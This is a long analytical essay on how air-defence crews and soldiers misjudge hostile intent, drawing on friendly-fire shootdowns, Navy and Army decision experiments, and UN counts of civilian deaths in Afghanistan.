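Much less is known about the loss of three American F-15E fighters on 2 March 2026, two days after war began between Iran and the United States. US Central Command announced the same day, in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the error.

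The remaining details come from press reports. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal account, based on "three people familiar with initial reports", that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 destroyed all three F-15Es. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* adds that the pilot reportedly launched three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. One drone had hit a base and killed six Americans, according to the Journal.

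In June, three men whom Iranian state television presented as the pilots of two F-5 jets said they had bombed an American camp in Kuwait on the day of the shootdown. They claimed that the raid had confused the Kuwaitis into firing on the F-15Es. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, noted that the story that a single Kuwaiti fighter shot down the F-15Es was still uncorroborated. The raid is plausible, because Central Command had mentioned Iranian aircraft. But the Iranian pilots could not have known what a Kuwaiti pilot believed when he fired.

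Valduga (2026) reports in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that by late September public information had still not fully explained the misidentification. He also reports that image analysts thought a missile from an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the jets. That would support part of the Journal's account, though not the claim about a single fighter.

In another case, on 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Central Command said Iranian drones and missiles had threatened shipping and American forces beforehand. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reported that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet. The investigation has only begun.

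### What the cases share

| | Flight 752 | Gettysburg | Kuwait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent real attack | None on Tehran; Iran had attacked American forces four hours earlier | Yes, that night | Yes, still under way |
| Expectation of another | Yes, strengthened by false reports of cruise missiles | Yes | Probable |
| Identification fault unknown to the shooter | Launcher misaligned by 105 degrees | IFF had failed | Not public |
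| Isolation from people who knew better | No contact with the coordination centre | Little time with the group; data link unreliable | Not public |
| Time | 43 seconds from classification to firing | Two shots about a minute apart | Not public |
| What the shooter took the target for | A cruise missile | Anti-ship cruise missiles | Not established; reportedly drones |
| Official finding | Iran blamed the operator; Canada also blamed commanders and airspace managers | The captain's decision was wrong, and people at several levels could have prevented it | None published |

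The Gettysburg fits the pattern best. Flight 752 fits most of it, and so does the Vincennes, which was already in a gunfight. The Kuwait case adds little except that it involved a real attack. The errors of 1988 were therefore not unique to the Vincennes, although the technical fault was different each time. Correcting one fault leaves crews exposed to the next if they cannot tell when an identification system has stopped working.

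The equipment faults began long before anyone had to decide whether to fire, so lack of time explains less about these shootdowns than it seems to. The Iranian operator had under a minute to decide, but his launcher had been misaligned for at least 80 minutes, and the Gettysburg's IFF trouble went back weeks. In that time, a crew could have checked the launcher against an airliner on a known route, or the IFF against a jet known to be friendly.

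The later cases also involve a different kind of mistake from the Vincennes. Rogers's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14, but he still had to judge what an F-14 pilot would do, and the pilot could have turned away. A cruise missile has no pilot, so once the operator in Tehran and the crew of the Gettysburg had mistaken their targets for missiles in flight, they had no intent left to judge and no reason to send a warning.

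These two crews believed that an attack had already begun, which is a hostile act. Abolishing the permission to fire on hostile intent would have forbidden Rogers's shot, at least at the aircraft, but left these crews free to fire. Better identification would do more to prevent mistakes like theirs than a stricter definition of imminence would.

### The nights when nothing went wrong

As with the Vincennes, investigators examined these cases because somebody had shot down the wrong aircraft. A condition that appears in every shootdown may simply be common in wartime, and we cannot rule that out without comparing these cases with times when crews correctly held fire or correctly destroyed a missile.

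A naval officer told reporters that the software problem behind the Gettysburg's IFF fault was "across the board" and not confined to that cruiser. More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in sustained combat in the region, and the Navy has not reported that any of the others shot down a friendly jet. The fault therefore can't be sufficient on its own to cause a shootdown, though it may make one much more likely.

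The same crews can also look reckless or excellent depending on the comparison. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the Truman's group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones around the time of the error. Adding the two F/A-18s gives six known targets, a third of them friendly. Over the longer campaign, that night's error looks rare, because a chart in the Navy's investigation shows more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack Navy forces since October 2023.

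Neither figure is a false-alarm rate. The 200 attempts show how often the Navy came under attack, and they include an unknown number of weapons that no ship needed to shoot down. Successful interceptions are evidence that crews can avoid missing real threats. Calculating a false-alarm rate would require a count of the harmless contacts that crews tracked, including every returning jet and passing airliner, and nobody has published one.

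The Tehran shootdown allows a small comparison of this kind, but Canada and Iran disagree about the facts. On the Canadian team's account, the crew let at least four airliners pass with the launcher misaligned before firing on another, while on Iran's account they fired on the first one to take off after they began watching. The launcher's records might show which account is right, but Iran has not released them.

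Records of near misses would help too. Investigators learned about the third jet that the Gettysburg's crew targeted because they were already examining the shots at the other two. If the crew had fired at none of them, the Navy would probably have had no investigation to release, even though the IFF system would have been just as broken.

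## Experiments on how people judge a threat

Admiral Fogarty's specialists had only one case to study when they tried to explain the Vincennes crew's false reports of a descent, whereas experimenters can run the same encounter many times and change one thing at a time. After a congressional inquiry suggested that emotional stress might have contributed to the shootdown, the US Navy set up the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme to learn how stress affects such decisions and what would help.

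### Crews in a simulated combat information centre

Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, summarise the programme's early studies of how ships' officers think. When officers were working out what was happening, 87% of their exchanges of information involved matching events to something they had seen before. In another 12%, they put together a story to explain events that did not fit. In 94% of cases, they chose what to do by recognising a standard tactic, based on the rules of engagement, that seemed to suit the situation.

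The rules therefore affect decisions under pressure, but mostly through the responses officers have already learned to associate with them, because an officer with a minute left is unlikely to be interpreting the definition of imminence.

The researchers also put experienced teams through simulated peacekeeping missions near a coast, with many ambiguous contacts and little time. Team members confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033. They misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and attached one aircraft's past behaviour to another. Some kept their first assessment to the end, whatever they learned later.

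These errors closely resemble those proposed in the two main explanations for the mistaken report of a descent on the Vincennes, the specialists' theory of scenario fulfilment and Cox's theory of mixed-up track numbers. Both explanations are more believable now that trained crews have made similar errors with nobody shooting at them. The tests can't show which explanation is right for 1988.

The programme's main remedy was a new display that plotted each aircraft's altitude and distance over time, so that nobody had to remember them. A later version added an arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it.

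Eight expert teams tested an early version of the display. Each team ran two scenarios with the display added to its usual equipment and two without it, and the researchers varied the order. With the display, the teams picked out more of the critical contacts in the early and middle parts of a scenario, as judged by five independent experts, but there was no difference in the late part. The teams were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats when they had the display.

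This is better evidence about misses than about false alarms. The officers thought the panel of evidence would help them avoid attacking friendly or neutral aircraft, but that was their opinion, not a count of harmless aircraft fired on. The display made no difference to how often teams warned contacts or illuminated them with radar. Several experts argued, reasonably, that holding back could be the right choice against a contact that posed no threat, so we can't tell from these rates whether a team showed good restraint or wasn't paying attention. The researchers also lacked the resources to find out which parts of the display had helped.

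TADMUS also tested team training, and after seven years its researchers reported that training and displays had each improved performance. It is less clear what training should aim for. In *Examining the effects of communication training and team composition*, Adelman, Christian and colleagues (1998) expected training to increase communication within Patriot air-defence teams. In the Navy experiment, the better display reduced talking because officers no longer had to ask each other for basic data. On the Vincennes, the petty officer who spoke in every gap on the voice circuit made matters worse. The amount a team talks is a poor measure of how well it is working unless somebody also checks whether what it says is true.

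### Which cues officers use

A later series of Navy studies examined what makes an aircraft seem threatening. In *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher report on personnel with an average of three and a half years at sea in air-defence roles on Aegis ships. The participants rated the threat from simulated aircraft, and the researchers recorded which cues each participant consulted and in what order.

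The studies identified 18 cues, but a participant typically used between 6 and 13. Six carried the most weight, in this order:

1. where the aircraft came from
2. its IFF reply
3. intelligence reports
4. altitude
5. how close it was to an airway
6. its radar signals

Participants first guessed what type of aircraft they were looking at, such as an airliner or a military jet. That guess determined which cues they checked and what values they expected. Liebhaber and Feher call this set of expectations a template. When a cue did not fit the template, participants adjusted the threat rating, and in about 36% of these cases they offered an explanation. The researchers found no evidence that anyone abandoned the original template.

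On the Vincennes, the first three cues all suggested an F-14. If Rogers's crew worked as these participants did, they had settled on a template before they considered the altitude, and a correct altitude reading might only have led them to explain why an F-14 was climbing.

But participants were also likely to change a threat rating when a single heavily weighted cue conflicted with their expectations. Admirals and generals disagreed about whether the false report of a descent was decisive, and this experiment partly supports both sides. A correct altitude report might well have lowered the crew's estimate of the danger without changing their minds about the type of aircraft.

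The number of cues participants examined was unrelated to how threatening they thought an aircraft was. This is evidence against the idea that Rogers fired because he had accumulated 16 reasons.

These are ratings of danger, not decisions to fire, and the researchers did not study how people form templates or what triggers them. Nearly all American air-defence officers learn about the Vincennes, so some of their behaviour in a simulator may be a response to that case.

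### The same facts in a different order

If cues are independent, the order in which a crew receives them should not matter. If one cue multiplies the odds of an attack by 50 and another divides them by ten, the odds end up five times as high in either order.

In *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, Adelman and Bresnick (1995) gave Patriot officers the same information about an aircraft in different orders, using the Army's simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under certain conditions, the officers identified the aircraft differently and took different action against it depending on the order.

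The direction of the effect varied. In *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, a study of Patriot officers, Adelman argued that officers give more weight to the first information (a primacy effect) if they can explain away the latest report, and to the latest information (a recency effect) if they can't. He found this in two-person teams as well as individuals, so a second person does not reliably correct the error.

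Two officers who learn the same two facts about an aircraft in a different order may judge it differently. Suppose the aircraft gives a friendly IFF reply and also strays from the corridor reserved for friendly flights. An officer who gets the reply first and decides the aircraft is friendly can attribute the detour to battle damage. One who learns about the detour first may decide it is an enemy, and may then suspect that the friendly reply is a trick.

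The order of *events* can be evidence. A boat that stops after a warning shot has responded to it, while one that stopped beforehand may not have noticed the shot. But the order in which reports reach an officer often depends more on which sensor or colleague was quickest, so it should not affect the officer's judgment.

Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989), in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, studied what happens after people commit to a view. Pairs of Army intelligence analysts read a battlefield scenario, chose which of three routes the enemy was most likely to attack along, and stated their confidence. They then received three batches of 15 reports each. In each batch, three reports supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral.

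The evidence was too evenly balanced to justify more confidence in either route. But Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) report in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* that the analysts tended to grow more confident in whichever route they had first chosen. They usually recognised when a report contradicted their choice, but they gave it less weight than supporting reports. They often treated contradicting reports as neutral, and sometimes as enemy deception.

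Suspecting deception is sensible in war, but if an analyst suspects it only in reports that contradict the chosen route, almost nothing the enemy does can change the analyst's mind.

Cheikes and colleagues repeated the test on a different problem, the unexplained explosion that killed sailors in a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. Their 24 participants worked for a research company, and half had experience as intelligence analysts. Everyone read 60 pieces of evidence about three possible causes. Half also used a grid to score each piece against every cause as they read it, a method some intelligence agencies recommend for avoiding bias.

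Participants again gave more weight to evidence that confirmed what they already believed. The grid reduced this bias, but only among people with no professional experience of analysis. The experiment had 12 experienced analysts, divided between two methods, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit for them. The result is still a reason to be cautious about the Navy's panel of evidence for and against, which uses a similar idea and is meant for experts.

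In both experiments, people mostly knew which way the evidence pointed but gave it too little weight. A crew member on the Vincennes who perceived a climb as a descent would have made a more extreme error. The experiments therefore make it more plausible that the crew discounted good evidence than that their expectations changed what they saw on the screen.

### Holding a gun and seeing one

Soldiers at checkpoints judge people by sight, often from a brief glimpse. In an experiment by the psychologists Jessica Witt and James Brockmole, described by Colorado State University (2012), students looked at pictures of people and decided whether each was holding a gun or something harmless, such as a shoe. Students who held a toy gun from a Nintendo Wii console were more inclined to report a gun in the picture than those who held a rubber ball. Simply having a gun in the room did not have the same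 effect.

Psychologists had begun to doubt many findings of this kind, in which the body supposedly influences judgement, because others could not reproduce them. Witt, Parnes and Tenhundfeld (2020) therefore ran a randomised trial in which participants held either a gun or a kitchen spatula. The effect appeared again, but it was small. Holding a gun slowed people's responses to a shoe relative to their responses to a gun, and made them about 1% more likely to mistake a harmless object for a gun.

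The result is more credible because it held up under a stricter test, but replication by a team without Witt would strengthen it further. Colorado State University's *Wielding a gun makes a shooter perceive others as wielding a gun* (2020) quotes her estimate of the practical effect it might have. If 100 armed officers each met 10 unarmed people a day for 100 days, they would make 1,000 such mistakes in 100,000 encounters. The estimate assumes that an error rate from pictures on a screen applies to people an officer can watch and talk to, and not every mistake would lead to a shot.

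This finding may matter for escalation of force, since one of its steps is to display a weapon. If raising a rifle also makes the soldier slightly more likely to see a weapon in the stranger's hands, the warning carries a risk that is not mentioned in the rules.

The psychologists Jolie Baumann and David DeSteno reported in 2010 that people they had made angry were more likely to mistake harmless objects for guns. Anger in effect lowers the firing threshold, so the observer accepts weaker evidence of a threat, even when the anger has nothing to do with the person being judged.

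Experimenters assign people at random to hold a gun or a spatula, so they can be fairly sure that the gun caused the difference, but they can't put participants in danger of being killed. According to Medical Xpress' *Wielding a gun makes a shooter perceive others* (2020), attitudes to guns, personality and impulsiveness made no apparent difference to the bias, but Witt had not yet tested fear or fatigue. Either might make the bias much larger. Fear might also make some people look more carefully, since they would have to live with killing the wrong person. Navy and Patriot simulators are more realistic because they use real officers and familiar equipment, but everyone in them knows that the missile isn't real. Laboratory results are therefore more useful for identifying the causes of an error than for predicting how often a frightened crew will make it.

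### When a computer rates the threat

The designers of the TADMUS display wanted it to present the available data clearly and leave the judgement to the officers. Liebhaber and Feher went further and turned their account of how officers think into an algorithm that rates the threat from each aircraft.

Researchers compared the algorithm's ratings with those of 17 experienced officers. The correlation was 0.71, and the algorithm differed from the officers no more than they differed from one another. This shows that it imitated them fairly well, but not that either the officers or the algorithm were right. Like the people it was modelled on, the algorithm starts from a template and checks the six main cues first, then checks the others only if one of the six is unexpected. Given an F-14 template and the Vincennes crew's false information, it might not have checked the other cues.

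An officer gains little when such an algorithm agrees with him, because both judge the same data in the same way. Treating the agreement as extra evidence would be another case of counting one cue twice. The algorithm would still avoid some errors that a tired crew might make, such as confusing two track numbers or forgetting an altitude, which were among the most common kinds of error in the Navy's tests.

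Air-defence officers told Liebhaber and Feher that they preferred ratings of high, medium and low because a number would make a threat rating look more precise than it is. Their concern is reasonable, but a captain who sees "medium" can't tell whether it means a 10% or a 50% chance of attack, and the threshold for firing may lie between the two.

People may also defer to a machine whose advice is uninformative. In two experiments that Colin Holbrook and colleagues published in 2024, participants tried to distinguish enemy fighters from civilians in a simulated drone mission, then heard a robot's opinion. The robot disagreed at random, but participants reversed their judgement in most cases where it disagreed, which substantially reduced their accuracy.

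The participants were not trained crews, who might have been less swayed by the random advice. Random advice can also reveal only excessive trust in a machine, but people make the opposite error too, as the Vincennes crew did. A more useful experiment would give officers an aid that is usually right, have it fail without warning, as the Gettysburg's IFF did, and measure how long they take to notice.

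### Training instead of legislation

Major Mark Martins, a US Army lawyer, argued in *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces* (1994) that the usual way armies try to control shooting ignores the limits of human thought under stress. He called it a "legislative" model, in which lawyers and staff officers draft rules and soldiers are supposed to interpret and apply them as citizens apply a statute. When shooting starts, he wrote, soldiers instead follow principles that repeated or powerful experiences have fixed in their minds.

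Martins's two main cases were opposite failures. When the truck bomber approached the Marines' compound in Beirut, neither of the sentries he describes had a loaded magazine in his rifle, although the rules on the cards in their pockets required one. In Somalia in 1993, Specialist James Mowris chased a fleeing man during a search for weapons and fired what he later called a warning shot into the dirt. The shot killed the man, Osman Asir, who was unarmed. A court-martial convicted Mowris of negligent homicide, though a senior officer later set the verdict aside. Martins notes that Mowris's platoon had received no training on the written rules.

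He proposed a short set of permanent rules that soldiers would rehearse in realistic scenarios until the right response came easily. Commanders could add to them for a particular mission. The initials spell RAMP:

- **Return** fire with aimed fire.
- **Anticipate** attack, using force first only on clear signs of hostile intent.
- **Measure** the amount of force, if time and circumstances permit.
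- **Protect** with deadly force only human life and property that the commander has designated.

The TADMUS studies support his account of how people decide. Officers who recognise a suitable tactic 94% of the time are relying on what they have practised, and more carefully drafted rules will help them only if the rules change that practice. In both of his cases, too, the soldiers had written rules but had not absorbed them.

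The same research also shows how training could go wrong. A practised response depends on recognising the situation correctly, and Liebhaber and Feher's participants kept their first template even when the evidence contradicted it. Soldiers who have often rehearsed their response to an ambush may react very quickly to a real one, but they may also see one where there is none. Experience in Afghanistan had trained the paratroopers, much as Martins describes, but they took the same habits to a relief mission in Haiti.

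RAMP does not remove this difficulty, because a soldier applying "Anticipate" must still recognise a clear sign of hostile intent, and the four words don't explain how to tell a bomber from a man speeding to hospital. Martins expected the training scenarios to teach that, so his proposal depends on which scenarios trainers choose. None of the experiments described here compared soldiers who had rehearsed RAMP with soldiers who had only read a card, so they test his reasoning about stress but not whether the training he proposed works.

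The experiments suggest how to design rehearsals. If every exercise ends in an attack, trainees learn to expect one from almost every contact, when the real rate may be closer to one in 500. Trainers can't run 499 uneventful exercises for each dangerous one, but they can include many in which a suspicious contact turns out to be harmless. They can also present the same facts in different orders, let equipment fail without warning, score a wrongful shot as seriously as a missed attacker, and mark trainees on whether they change their minds when the evidence changes.

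## Civilian deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan

Soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan had to judge hostile intent thousands of times, often in fear of their lives. One American military lawyer told Gaston that his legal team in Afghanistan got at least one or two calls a day from troops asking about self-defence or hostile intent. Nobody kept a full record of these decisions, especially when no one fired. The remaining evidence is a count of the dead, some military studies and the memories of people who were there.

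### Checkpoints, night raids and air strikes

American troops at checkpoints and around convoys learned to respond to an approaching car with "five S's": shout, shock (with a dazzling laser or a spotlight), show a weapon, take a split second to look again, and shoot. These steps were meant to help them find out whether the driver was hostile, whereas an earlier version of the list set out how much force to use against someone they had already judged hostile.

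Warning signals work only if the driver notices and understands them. Soldiers interviewed for the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), which draws on about 50 interviews, described many drivers who didn't. Some had faulty brakes or a loud radio, and others were on the phone, drunk or not wearing their glasses. One officer said that nine times out of ten, people who came too close "just weren't paying attention". But an Army lawyer said that if a car kept speeding after a warning shot, troops would infer that the driver had seen the shot, knew the rules and was breaking them on purpose.

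Each night raid began as an offensive operation, in which troops entered a home in the dark to look for a suspect. Once inside, they could fire in self-defence at anyone who seemed hostile. People woken by soldiers breaking down the door might shout, run or jump up, so the raid could cause the behaviour that the troops had to interpret. A former senior American commander told Gaston that a woman who shone a light at soldiers coming through her door was showing hostile intent, because she was making them visible to the enemy.

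Air crews judged intent from much farther away. Troops on the ground could call in a strike by declaring "troops in contact", meaning they faced an immediate threat, or a pilot could decide to fire in their defence. A crew in no danger could therefore fire in self-defence on behalf of friendly troops anywhere in its area. The Army lawyer pointed out that if a man was digging an irrigation ditch at night, troops on the ground might recognise what he was doing, while a helicopter crew might think he was burying a bomb.

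### What the UN counted

The UN Assistance Mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA) published yearly counts of civilian deaths. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic compiled the figures for deaths caused by "pro-government forces", meaning Afghan, American and other international forces.

| Year | All deaths caused by pro-government forces | Air strikes | Searches and night raids | Checkpoints and convoys |
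|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 828 | 552 | Not counted | 41 |
| 2009 | 596 | 359 | 98 | 36 |
| 2010 | 440 | 171 | 80 | 45 |
| 2011 | 410 | 187 | 63 | 38 |
| 2012 | 316 | 126 | 54 | 14 |
| 2013 | 341 | 118 | 37 | 31 |
| Total | 2,931 | 1,513 | 332 | 205 |

The three kinds of operation killed 2,050 civilians, about 70% of the total. The figure for searches is too low because UNAMA did not count them separately in 2008. Excluding 2008, searches account for about 16% of the deaths rather than 11%. The table does not include casualties caused by the Taliban and other insurgents, who were responsible for most civilian casualties in the war.

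Not all of the 2,050 died because somebody misjudged their intent. The air-strike column includes deaths from planned attacks as well as from strikes in self-defence. Some of the dead were bystanders. In Kandahar in July 2010, troops killed two civilians while firing at a man who, according to the Pentagon, had shown hostile intent. Troops could also respond to a real attack with far too much force. In March 2007, before these counts began, Marines near Jalalabad survived a car bomb, then fired on the surrounding cars and fields, killing 19 civilians.

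Researchers working for the US military thought mistakes about intent were a major cause of civilian casualties. The Center for Army Lessons Learned wrote in 2012 that the "vast majority" of civilian casualties occurred in engagements based on self-defence. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), by the Pentagon's Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis office, named misidentification as the primary cause in Afghanistan and said it often began with a mistaken perception of hostile intent. A report by CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US military, attributed about half of all American-caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan to misidentification.

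Half of the 2,931 deaths the UN counted would be nearly 1,500. This is only a rough guide, because CNA's estimate covers only American forces and is for casualties, which normally include the injured.

General Stanley McChrystal, who took command of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan (ISAF) in 2009, said of shootings at checkpoints and near convoys that his troops had "shot an amazing number of people" and that, as far as he knew, none had proved to be a threat (quoted in Shortland, Sari and Nader, *Recounting the Dead*, 2019). Base rates would predict this on roads where nearly every driver was harmless, though his remark was not a statistic.

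### How ordinary conduct became a sign of attack

A senior military lawyer told Gaston that in Afghanistan in 2002 the only hostile intent he looked for was "a guy with a weapon". Later, an attacker might be a man calling in mortar fire on a mobile phone, or the driver of a car full of explosives. Once attackers stopped carrying visible weapons, troops had to judge intent from behaviour that attackers shared with civilians.

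Digging is the clearest example. Somebody burying a roadside bomb has to dig, so soldiers who had studied bombings learned to associate digging with bombs. At first they didn't know how many harmless people dug in the same places at the same hours. "Just having a shovel was enough," an American commander said of the early period in Iraq. Troops later learned that Iraqi farmers dug at night to avoid the heat. In 2012 an American lawyer estimated that perhaps a third of people would once have considered a man digging by the road at night hostile, but that nobody did any longer.

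Interviewees called this a learning curve, but the problem remained. In 2011 a British journalist was on patrol with US Marines in Helmand, a southern province with some of the heaviest fighting, when the patrol saw a man crossing a river with a yellow plastic can. Afghans carried water and fuel in these cans, and insurgents made bombs from them. The Marines shot him on sight and found no weapon or bomb-making materials. According to the journalist, they then asked permission to shoot whoever came to collect the body, and their superiors refused.

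Troops also killed people who ran away during night raids, on the theory that running was a tactical manoeuvre. One platoon commander mistook the sickles of four women cutting grass for weapons and had his men fire an anti-tank missile at them. Several interviewees described a brief practice in Iraq of leaving out wire or other bomb-making material and shooting whoever picked it up. This was worse than misreading a cue, because the soldiers had created the cue themselves, and anyone might pick up useful wire.

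Official vocabulary could make weak evidence sound stronger. Before an American air strike on vehicles carrying Afghan civilians in Uruzgan province in February 2010, a voice on the radio recording cited a "demonstration of hostile intent", "tactical movement" and intercepted radio chatter. Holder (2022), in *Compliance Trap*, examines how the personnel identified the passengers as "military aged males", dismissed the possible presence of women and children, and described the driving as "tactical manoeuvring" or "flanking". He argues that they were so good at establishing a lawful target that they failed to examine the scene in any other way.

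Interpreting a convoy's route as "flanking" is dangerous because almost any route can fit the theory that the convoy is hostile. A convoy that drives towards troops may be closing in for an attack, and one that drives past them may be flanking. The crew needed to ask what the same vehicles would have done if they were carrying families on a journey.

Afghans learned to anticipate the soldiers' suspicions. In a photograph from October 2009, boys lift their shirts as they watch a British patrol, apparently to show that they aren't wearing suicide vests.

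### Five scenes and four armies

Gaston asked soldiers, commanders and lawyers about five common situations. The interviews, held in 2012 and from 2014 to 2016, also included UN investigators and journalists. The table summarises what people from each army said they could do. British troops appear twice because their government put them on peacekeeping rules in July 2007 and briefly relaxed those rules in 2009.

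| Could troops fire on someone who... | United States | Britain, to mid-2007 | Britain, later | Germany, from mid-2009 | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| was about to shoot? | Yes | Yes | Generally no | Yes | Mostly no |
| had fired, then dropped the weapon? | Yes | Doubtful | No | About half said yes | No, unless he was still manoeuvring |
| was carrying a mortar? | Not for that alone | Sometimes | No | Reluctant | No |
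| was digging where bombs were common? | Yes, with reason to suspect a bomb | Yes, if sure | No | In theory, but rarely sure enough | Only on a specific order |
| was watching troops and phoning? | Yes, if linked to an attack | Yes | No | No | No |

The British answers are the most informative because the same army, under the same domestic law, gave nearly opposite answers before and after its government changed the rules. German troops became more permissive about using force in 2009, when their government let them respond to hostile intent. One German commander said that early that year his men would have waited for a gunman to shoot first, but by late summer they no longer had to.

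Rules don't fully explain why American troops were readier to fire. Their tours lasted 12 to 18 months, compared with typically four to six for many Europeans, and were often in more violent areas. Soldiers said that newcomers misread normal life, and that troops who had lost friends began to see threats everywhere. Near the end of a tour, troops knew the area better but were less willing to take risks. American troops also had more intercepted calls and live translation, so they could more often tell what a man on a phone was saying, and some of their extra readiness to fire may have rested on better evidence.

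French troops are a partial counterexample. They faced frequent attacks in Kapisa province, and an ambush nearby killed ten of them in 2008. If anything, they responded by patrolling less, and they still gave strict answers about when they could fire.

These answers describe what people remembered or believed, often years later, and the interviewees were not a random sample. The study also overlaps with the Harvard clinic's, since the clinic ran the first phase of interviews. Both quote an investigator, apparently the same person, who called the American use of hostile intent "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties, so the reports don't provide independent support on that point.

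### When self-defence ended the inquiry

Investigators told Gaston that a claim of self-defence made a death harder to examine. The legal question was whether the soldier had felt threatened, and often the only evidence was his word against that of an Afghan witness. Military lawyers were reluctant to second-guess a soldier who said his life had been in danger. Only a few cases went to trial, and nearly all ended in dismissal or acquittal. A UN investigator said that by 2012 hostile intent had become a "very convenient excuse".

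Official statements often left out what the person had done before being shot, which an outsider would need to know to judge a claim of hostile intent. In March 2010, troops searching for a Taliban commander in Wardak province called on everyone to come out, then found a man inside a building and shot him. The Pentagon's press release said that they had reacted to "what they thought was hostile intent" and that he turned out to be elderly, but it did not describe what he had done.

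ISAF's restrictions on force made an exception for self-defence, because no commander wanted to forbid troops to protect themselves. This also gave some commanders a reason to claim self-defence when the threat was remote. On the night of 3 September 2009, Colonel Georg Klein, the German commander in Kunduz, ordered an air strike on two hijacked fuel tankers that were stuck in mud, where local people had gathered to collect the fuel. He declared "troops in contact", on the theory that the tankers were an imminent threat to his base. The strike killed an estimated 100 to 150 people, mostly civilians.

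A senior commander who served there soon afterwards told Gaston that Klein could have obtained the strike only by declaring troops in contact. A journalist who had seen some of the investigation material said the Germans had "manufactured hostile intent". Others thought that recent losses had given troops at the base a siege mentality and that their fear was real. Either way, a rule meant to restrain air strikes had given Klein an incentive to describe a distant danger as immediate.

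### Changes at checkpoints and on the battlefield

The best evidence that shootings could fall quickly comes from checkpoints and convoys in Iraq. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis counted more than 500 civilian casualties from escalation of force there in the first half of 2005, eight times the highest figure for a similar period in Afghanistan. Iraq had more traffic and different roads, so the figures aren't a direct measure of how careful troops were in each country. The shooting of a car carrying the Italian journalist Giuliana Sgrena and her rescuers drew wide attention to the problem.

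The office said the changes that followed in mid-2005 were widely seen as successful. But figures cited by the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic still show 480 deaths and injuries in the second half of that year. The large drop, to 200, came in the first half of 2006, after General Peter Chiarelli took over the main operational command. He standardised checkpoint procedures and made warning shots a last resort. He also told troops to consider how many people were in a car, because suicide bombers usually drove alone.

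This last instruction gave soldiers a sign to look for that could suggest a driver was harmless. A full car is much more likely to be carrying a family than a bomb, and a bomber who wants to pass for a family has to find passengers. Sectarian violence in Iraq rose sharply in early 2006, so the drop in casualties can't be explained by the country becoming calmer. Fewer patrols or less traffic might explain part of it.

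In Afghanistan, successive ISAF commanders issued tactical directives, which told troops how to use the force that the rules allowed:

- **December 2008.** General David McKiernan told troops to minimise deaths in escalation-of-force incidents.
- **July 2009.** McChrystal limited air strikes on residential areas. According to Fox News (2015), troops could enter homes only with Afghan forces.
- **March 2010.** He required night raiders to coordinate with Afghan officials and elders, and to have women search women and children.
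- **August 2010.** General David Petraeus repeated the aim of protecting civilians but put more emphasis on protecting troops.
- **December 2011 and June 2012.** General John Allen issued new rules for night operations. After a strike killed 18 civilians, he limited air strikes on homes to self-defence when troops had no other option.

The public parts of these directives don't mention hostile intent. They mostly changed decisions made before a soldier had to judge intent, such as whether to bomb a house or enter one at night. In 2012 ISAF did clarify the term in a classified procedure for escalation of force.

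Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found that laser dazzlers and pen flares could stop a driver before troops had to shoot, and gave troops time to assess intent. Long-range optics helped soldiers tell a long-handled tool from a weapon. But units did not always have this equipment or use it, and some orders inadvertently ruled out non-lethal options.

Commanders also needed to know how the deaths were happening. According to a case study from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), ISAF's civilian casualty tracking cell began in 2008 in a modest form. Reliable numbers date only from 2009, the eighth year of the war. The cell grew into a team that studied incidents and fed the results into training. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis compared several tactical directives and found that they worked better when they addressed the factors that had contributed to casualties.

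### Better practice or a changing war?

Civilian deaths caused by pro-government forces fell by 59% between 2008 and 2013, from 828 to 341. About nine-tenths of the fall was in deaths from air strikes. Deaths these forces caused by other means fell unevenly, from 276 to 223.

The early part of the decline is easier to attribute to the directives. Civilian deaths from air strikes fell by more than two thirds between 2008 and 2010, while foreign troop numbers were rising and ISAF was moving into heavily contested parts of Helmand and Kandahar. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis also found that air strikes that harmed civilians caused fewer civilian casualties on average. Flying fewer missions would reduce the number of such strikes but wouldn't, by itself, reduce the average number of casualties in each.

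The later years are harder to interpret. UNAMA attributed the fall in air-strike deaths partly to fewer operations and fewer attacks that required air support. It could not tell whether night-raid casualties dropped in 2012 because of better practice or fewer raids. The number of casualties per raid would help to settle this, but the military classified much of the information needed to calculate it.

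Changes in checkpoint deaths do not closely match the dates of the directives. UNAMA credited McKiernan's guidance with reducing these deaths in 2008, but the published directive is dated 30 December, so only earlier guidance could have had that effect. Deaths then rose from 36 in 2009 to 45 in 2010. Shortland and colleagues cite an analysis that found escalation-of-force casualties halved after ISAF issued new directives. Both findings may be correct, because UNAMA's figures include deaths caused by Afghan forces and exclude injuries.

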